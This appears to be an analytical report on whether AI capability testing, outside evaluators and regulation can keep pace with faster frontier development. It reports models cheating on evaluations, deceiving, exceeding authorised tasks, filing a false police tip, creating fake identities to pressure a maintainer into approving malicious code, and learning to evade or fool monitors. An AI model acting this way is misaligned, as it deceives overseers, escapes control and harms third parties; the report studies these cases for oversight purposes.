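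A high score is stronger evidence about a model's ability than a low score. If a model completes a 40-hour task without cheating, it can do that task, whether or not it knew it was being tested. If it fails, it may lack the ability, but it may also have refused, run out of tokens, failed on purpose or been given a faulty task. Testers have to rule out these other causes before they conclude that the model can't do the task.

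OpenAI gives a new model less reason to suspect a test by having it continue from records of real use of an earlier model. Transformer reports that in such a simulation of coding work by OpenAI's own employees, Sol did something a user would probably not expect and would strongly object to in about one task in 400. The method is well suited to estimating how a model will behave in ordinary use, but much less useful for finding the limits of what it can do, because people seldom ask for work they think the current model can't manage.

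## Whether evaluators and regulators can keep up

At METR's original rate, the length of tasks AI can complete doubled every seven months, and a two-week evaluation took about a fifteenth of that time. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the same evaluation takes about an eighth, so evaluators who work at a constant speed fall further behind. Two weeks is still a short delay, but building new tasks, investigating a company from the inside and passing laws take longer.

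### How long testing takes

A METR evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, although the runs could in theory finish in a day. According to METR's results page, the extra time goes to fixing the testing software and tasks, restarting some runs and learning how a new model behaves. The delay before publication varies much more. METR added o3's time horizon to the page on the day OpenAI released the model, Claude Opus 4.6's 15 days after release and Gemini 3 Pro's 11 weeks after release.

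Building new tasks takes even longer. METR was building longer tasks in the autumn of 2025 but didn't publish the first results from TH2 until November 2026. The table shows how much the frontier time horizon grows during each kind of delay if it doubles every 3.6 months.

| Period | Length | Growth in the horizon |
|---|---|---|
| One standard METR evaluation | 1 to 2 weeks | 5 to 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.6 | 73 days | 1.6 times |
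| METR's assessment inside Anthropic | 78 days | 1.6 times |
| From Anthropic's models of 15 July to METR's published review of their risks | 113 days | 2 times |
| Six months of building tasks | 6 months | 3.2 times |
| From METR's early work on longer tasks to TH2 | about a year | 10 times |

A standard evaluation fits easily between two major releases, but a deep investigation may not. METR's team was at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. During that time, METR published evaluations of two new Anthropic models, Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September and, according to METR's *Updates* page, Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September.

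Companies also have models that the public can't see. METR formed its judgment of Claude Mythos 5.2 on 23 September and published it 47 days later, long enough for the horizon to grow by a third. Public knowledge trails by at least that long, since Anthropic had the model before METR assessed it. A test just before release also comes too late to prevent any harm a model does while a company uses it internally, as METR argued in a January 2025 post on why pre-deployment testing is not an adequate framework for managing AI risk.

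Money is probably not the main obstacle. In late 2025 METR was seeking about $5 million for each of its three main lines of work, and by August 2026 it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months. METR can use that money to hire more people, but timing a person on a week-long task still takes a week.

### What safety frameworks need from tests

A company's safety framework typically lists dangerous abilities, sets a threshold for each and requires stronger safeguards once a model crosses it. To keep the lighter safeguards, the company has to argue that its model is still below the threshold, and the simplest way is to show that the model scores low on a hard test.

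Suppose a company thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model has crossed a threshold. If models above the threshold do badly on a hard test 2% of the time and models below it do badly 50% of the time, a bad result lowers the chance to about 0.4%. On an easy test, 98% of models above the threshold and 90% of those just below it might get nearly full marks. A nearly perfect score would then raise the chance only to about 11%, so the company would learn very little from the test, even though its framework calls for it.

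Anthropic's best task-based tests for automated AI research had saturated by the time it published its August 2026 risk report, according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The company kept its risk rating at "low", but with noticeably less confidence than before.

Where evaluations fall short, other evidence is needed. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says that Anthropic's February report relied substantially on evidence the public could not see, including internal research tests, monitoring for signs of acceleration and a survey of how staff used the models. In its original review of that report, METR found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion. The survey had problems, and the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could automate all of it.

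Expert judgment is more flexible than a fixed test, but it depends on what the experts are shown. METR based its assessment of Mythos 5.1 primarily on benchmark scores, questionnaire answers and an employee interview provided by Anthropic, and used its own tests only to complement them. An outside expert can notice a weak argument in such material but is less likely to notice something the company left out.

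A framework can also set a threshold that doesn't depend on any single test, such as Anthropic's threshold for AI doubling the rate of progress. According to Cotra, Anthropic only has to expect a doubling for the threshold to be met, as long as AI is a plausible cause.

A threshold of this kind can't saturate, but it takes a long time to confirm that a company has crossed it. On Epoch AI's index, Anthropic's models gained about 13 points a year before late 2025 and about 25 a year afterwards. Those two rates lead to scores only three points apart after three months, which is about the margin of error on a single model's score, and twelve points apart after a year. A company may spend most of a year above the threshold before the public data confirm it.

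Judgments about when this threshold is met have already differed by months. In a securities filing in early November, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks the company already has. METR did not publish its view that the models of 15 July had plausibly crossed the threshold until 5 November, about one doubling time later.

### A shelved model and a false police tip

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which examine how a model behaves rather than how capable it is. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do, according to Reuters (2026) in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

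These tests could change a decision because they found something. A test has to provoke deception to find it, but one clear case is informative however capable the model is. A test meant to establish that a model lacks an ability has to be harder than anything the model can do. So behavioural tests should stay useful for longer than capability tests, as long as models don't learn to behave well only when they recognise a test. But OpenAI was applying its own standard to its own results, and nobody outside the company could have forced it to.

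In July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The police marked the tip as spam, so it did little harm, but Anthropic took two months to detect and report it. The police called that delay "unacceptable", as Fortune (2026) reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*. Haiku 4.5 was not an especially capable model, so the delay can't be blamed on AI becoming too capable to oversee.

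Anthropic was also slow to notice a problem with its safeguards. According to the commentary on the August risk report, the company disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automatic filters that screen for dangerous requests, and revised its assessment of chemical and biological risk as a result. At the current rate, the length of tasks AI can complete doubles about three times in eleven months.

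In the spring of 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks testing the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents and found several new weaknesses. METR and Redwood Research later did the same at OpenAI. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected systems in use, though METR has not verified this. A three-week test is short enough to repeat several times a year, and it can reveal faults in monitoring that benchmark scores would not.

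Testing can itself cause incidents. Anthropic says that in a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code. The institute says it has found no evidence of real-world harm. Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations after finding that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites. This makes the tests safer but less like real use, and building a convincing imitation of the internet takes time.

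### What outside evaluators may see and publish

The terms of METR's recent evaluations and reviews vary widely. METR could not pin down a time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated. For that evaluation, METR worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI gave it access to the model's raw reasoning and a version without the usual safeguards. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they call their review relatively lightweight. The assessment of acceleration at Anthropic was much more in-depth.

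| METR publication in 2026 | What METR had | What the company could do to the text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June | Access to the model and its reasoning, written answers | Withhold approval; block conclusions based on non-public information |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September | Ten business days with the model, company data, an interview | Review and edit the summary before METR signed off |
| Misalignment risk, October | Anthropic's internal risk report | Veto publication or redact any part |
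| Acceleration at Anthropic, November | Eleven weeks of internal data and interviews | Redact any non-public information |

The companies used these powers less than they could have. METR had an informal understanding with OpenAI that OpenAI's review would cover only confidential information, and Anthropic redacted nothing from the October review. But METR says readers shouldn't take the Sol evaluation as robust formal oversight, because OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions. Readers can't tell from a favourable report whether an unfavourable one would have been published.

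The November terms were better in this respect. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, and had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. However, the redactions covered most of METR's best evidence, including intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress and forecasts. Anthropic's stated reason was that rival developers could use the confidential details to speed up their own work. The concern is legitimate because a precise account of what makes Anthropic's research faster would help its competitors.

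Giving evaluators deeper access to a company can make their reports harder to check. Anyone could repeat an evaluation that used only a public model, but almost nobody can repeat one that relied on the company's research records, which are the most relevant to how fast the company is moving. A second evaluator with the same access could check the first without making anything public, but for now the companies choose who evaluates them.

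Anthropic also limited what METR could investigate. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between improving capabilities and safety work. METR had not yet reached a conclusion, so there is no sign that Anthropic was suppressing a bad result. But an auditor with legal powers would not have had to accept the change.

### What the law requires

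The testing laws in force by late 2026 leave companies a lot of discretion. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment and describe any outside evaluators' role. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law doesn't specify which tests to run, how long testing must last or what result should stop a release.

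SB 53 covers models that companies use only internally. Every three months by default, developers must send the state a summary of their assessment of the catastrophic risks from this use. At METR's latest estimate of the growth rate, the length of tasks AI can complete grows by about 80% in three months.

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Providers must also report serious incidents without undue delay. The Act set August 2026 as the date from which the European Commission could enforce these duties. But requiring providers to use the best available test doesn't help much if models can already complete nearly all of its tasks.

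Government institutes add more expertise than authority. The UK set up its AI Security Institute as a testing and research body, not a regulator. Its American counterpart within NIST, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, was likewise meant to work through voluntary agreements with companies. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, companies pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The pledge carries some weight because it is public, but breaking it is not in itself illegal.

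### Evaluators inside the companies

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment, desks and access to its internal tools. Anthropic argues that some safety evidence is too sensitive to publish, so someone independent should read it and report what it implies. It is also working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic thinks evaluators need expertise and must not hold equity in the company they evaluate.

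Employee-like access could shorten several of the delays in the table above. An evaluator with this access doesn't need new accounts and agreements for every model, and can examine models long before release. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) cites Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, as saying that the evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter too.

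In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, isn't meaningfully independent and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the standards for financial auditors would probably require METR to step aside.

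METR's team at Anthropic was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people. One member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR took no payment from Anthropic apart from free use of its models for the assessment, but it acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

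Yet METR contradicted its host by telling the public that Anthropic had plausibly crossed a threshold that Anthropic said it hadn't, while the company was preparing to sell shares. Gyges is right about authority, and Amodei's comparison with the supervisors who work inside banks fails on that point, because a bank can't end its supervision when it dislikes the findings. METR can tell the public about a problem, and the evidence so far suggests that it will, but it can't make a company fix it.

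### Measuring the oversight gap

Evaluators could also track how companies do research and how closely people oversee it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines the "oversight gap" as the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Automation can change both amounts. It frees researchers to check results, and agents leave detailed logs that people don't. But automation also produces more work to check, and researchers who no longer write the code may stop understanding it well enough to find mistakes.

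If agents write ten times as much code as people did, with half as many errors per line, the total number of errors still rises fivefold. If reviewers used to read all the code and can read no more than before, they now check only a tenth of it. The oversight gap would then be much larger even though errors per line had fallen.

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics, including how researchers spend their time, how often AI contributes to high-stakes decisions, what permissions agents have and how often agents try to subvert controls. The metrics work best together. For example, a rise in high-stakes use would be more worrying if reviewers were also finding more defects in AI-generated work. Governments could collect the most sensitive figures confidentially and publish industry-wide totals, which would address part of the redaction problem.

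Except for the capability evaluations, these metrics don't require a supply of harder tasks, so they avoid the main reason capability tests run out. They depend on cooperation instead. One metric that Chan and colleagues consider relatively straightforward for companies is how a company distributes its computing power, which is close to the check that Anthropic dropped.

### Waiting before the next model

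If testing can't go faster, development could go more slowly. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, called in September for slower capability gains so that "risk prevention has time to keep up". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation built on risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of frontier AI development. The essay rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable.

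The speed limit would make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself and delayed pretraining its next model from November to January. Fourteen days is just enough for a standard METR evaluation if nothing goes wrong. METR's assessment inside Anthropic took 78 days, so an investigation of that depth would fit only within the longer wait.

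A wait of this kind delays research by less than its full length, because work continues with the older model. If the new model would make research 20% faster, a company that waits 90 days to use it misses out on 18 days of work at the old pace, which it can make up in 15 days once it has the model. A 14-day wait sets the company back about two days. If the new model would double the pace of research, the 90-day wait would set it back 45 days. The rule would therefore slow companies most when a new model speeds up research most, which is also when testers have the most to learn.

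Critics who want a real slowdown think Anthropic's training delay of at least six weeks is far too little. The AI Futures Project modelled the delay and found that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. A small effect is plausible, because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues and the delay doesn't bind its competitors. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown (*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, 2026). The United States' lead over China is much shorter than that, so Lifland wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then try to negotiate an international agreement.

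David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, objects from the other side. He called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that end up serving the companies they are supposed to restrain (Axios, 2026, *AI leaders beg*). Anthropic could afford audits and embedded evaluators more easily than a small competitor could, and its staff would know best how to meet requirements modelled on its practices. Regulatory capture is a weaker explanation for the waiting period, which would most hurt whichever company had just built a much stronger model. In November 2026 that was as likely to be Anthropic as anyone. The charge is a good reason to let someone other than the leading companies write the details, but it doesn't affect whether testers need the time.

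The two objections also concern different goals. A forecast wait of two or three days is far too short if the aim is to postpone dangerous AI. It could still be long enough to finish testing a model before putting it to work, provided the test takes less time than the wait.

### Letting AI do more of the testing

Evaluators could also use AI to speed up their own work. Most of the one to two weeks METR spends on an evaluation goes to repairs, restarts and reviews, and coding agents are good at several of these jobs. METR already uses language models to search for cheating. If AI could cut eight days of a ten-day evaluation to two, the whole evaluation would take four days. AI is less promising for building tasks for now, because METR's staff found no use for the evaluations that models designed for them, and measuring how long people take on a task still requires waiting for them to finish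 it.

Even if testing gets faster, it can still fall behind if development speeds up more. Suppose testing takes 10 days of a 100-day development cycle. If AI makes development twice as fast and testing one and a half times as fast, testing takes nearly 7 days out of 50, so its share of the cycle rises from 10% to 13%. Chan and colleagues think safety research may be harder to accelerate than capabilities research, because it is harder to measure whether a model has become safer than whether it has become more capable.

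Automation can probably help most with monitoring. A company's agents do too much for people to read, but another model can read all of it. In METR's experiments from 2025, monitors that could read a model's reasoning were highly effective when the model needed that reasoning for its task, largely because it nearly always wrote out its plan for evading the monitor. This advantage might not last. METR also trained a model with 8 billion parameters directly against a monitor based on GPT-4o, which Epoch AI estimates to be about 25 times as large, and the smaller model learned to fool it.

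Models with longer time horizons were better at monitoring and also better at evading monitors. A company can monitor a new model with an equally capable one, but the two might share faults. It can also use an older model that it has had longer to test, but the gap in ability then grows with every release. METR hopes to measure how much weaker a monitor can safely be than the model it watches. If the safe gap is a fixed number of doublings in time horizon, a shorter doubling time means companies will have to replace their trusted monitors more often and have less time to test each replacement.
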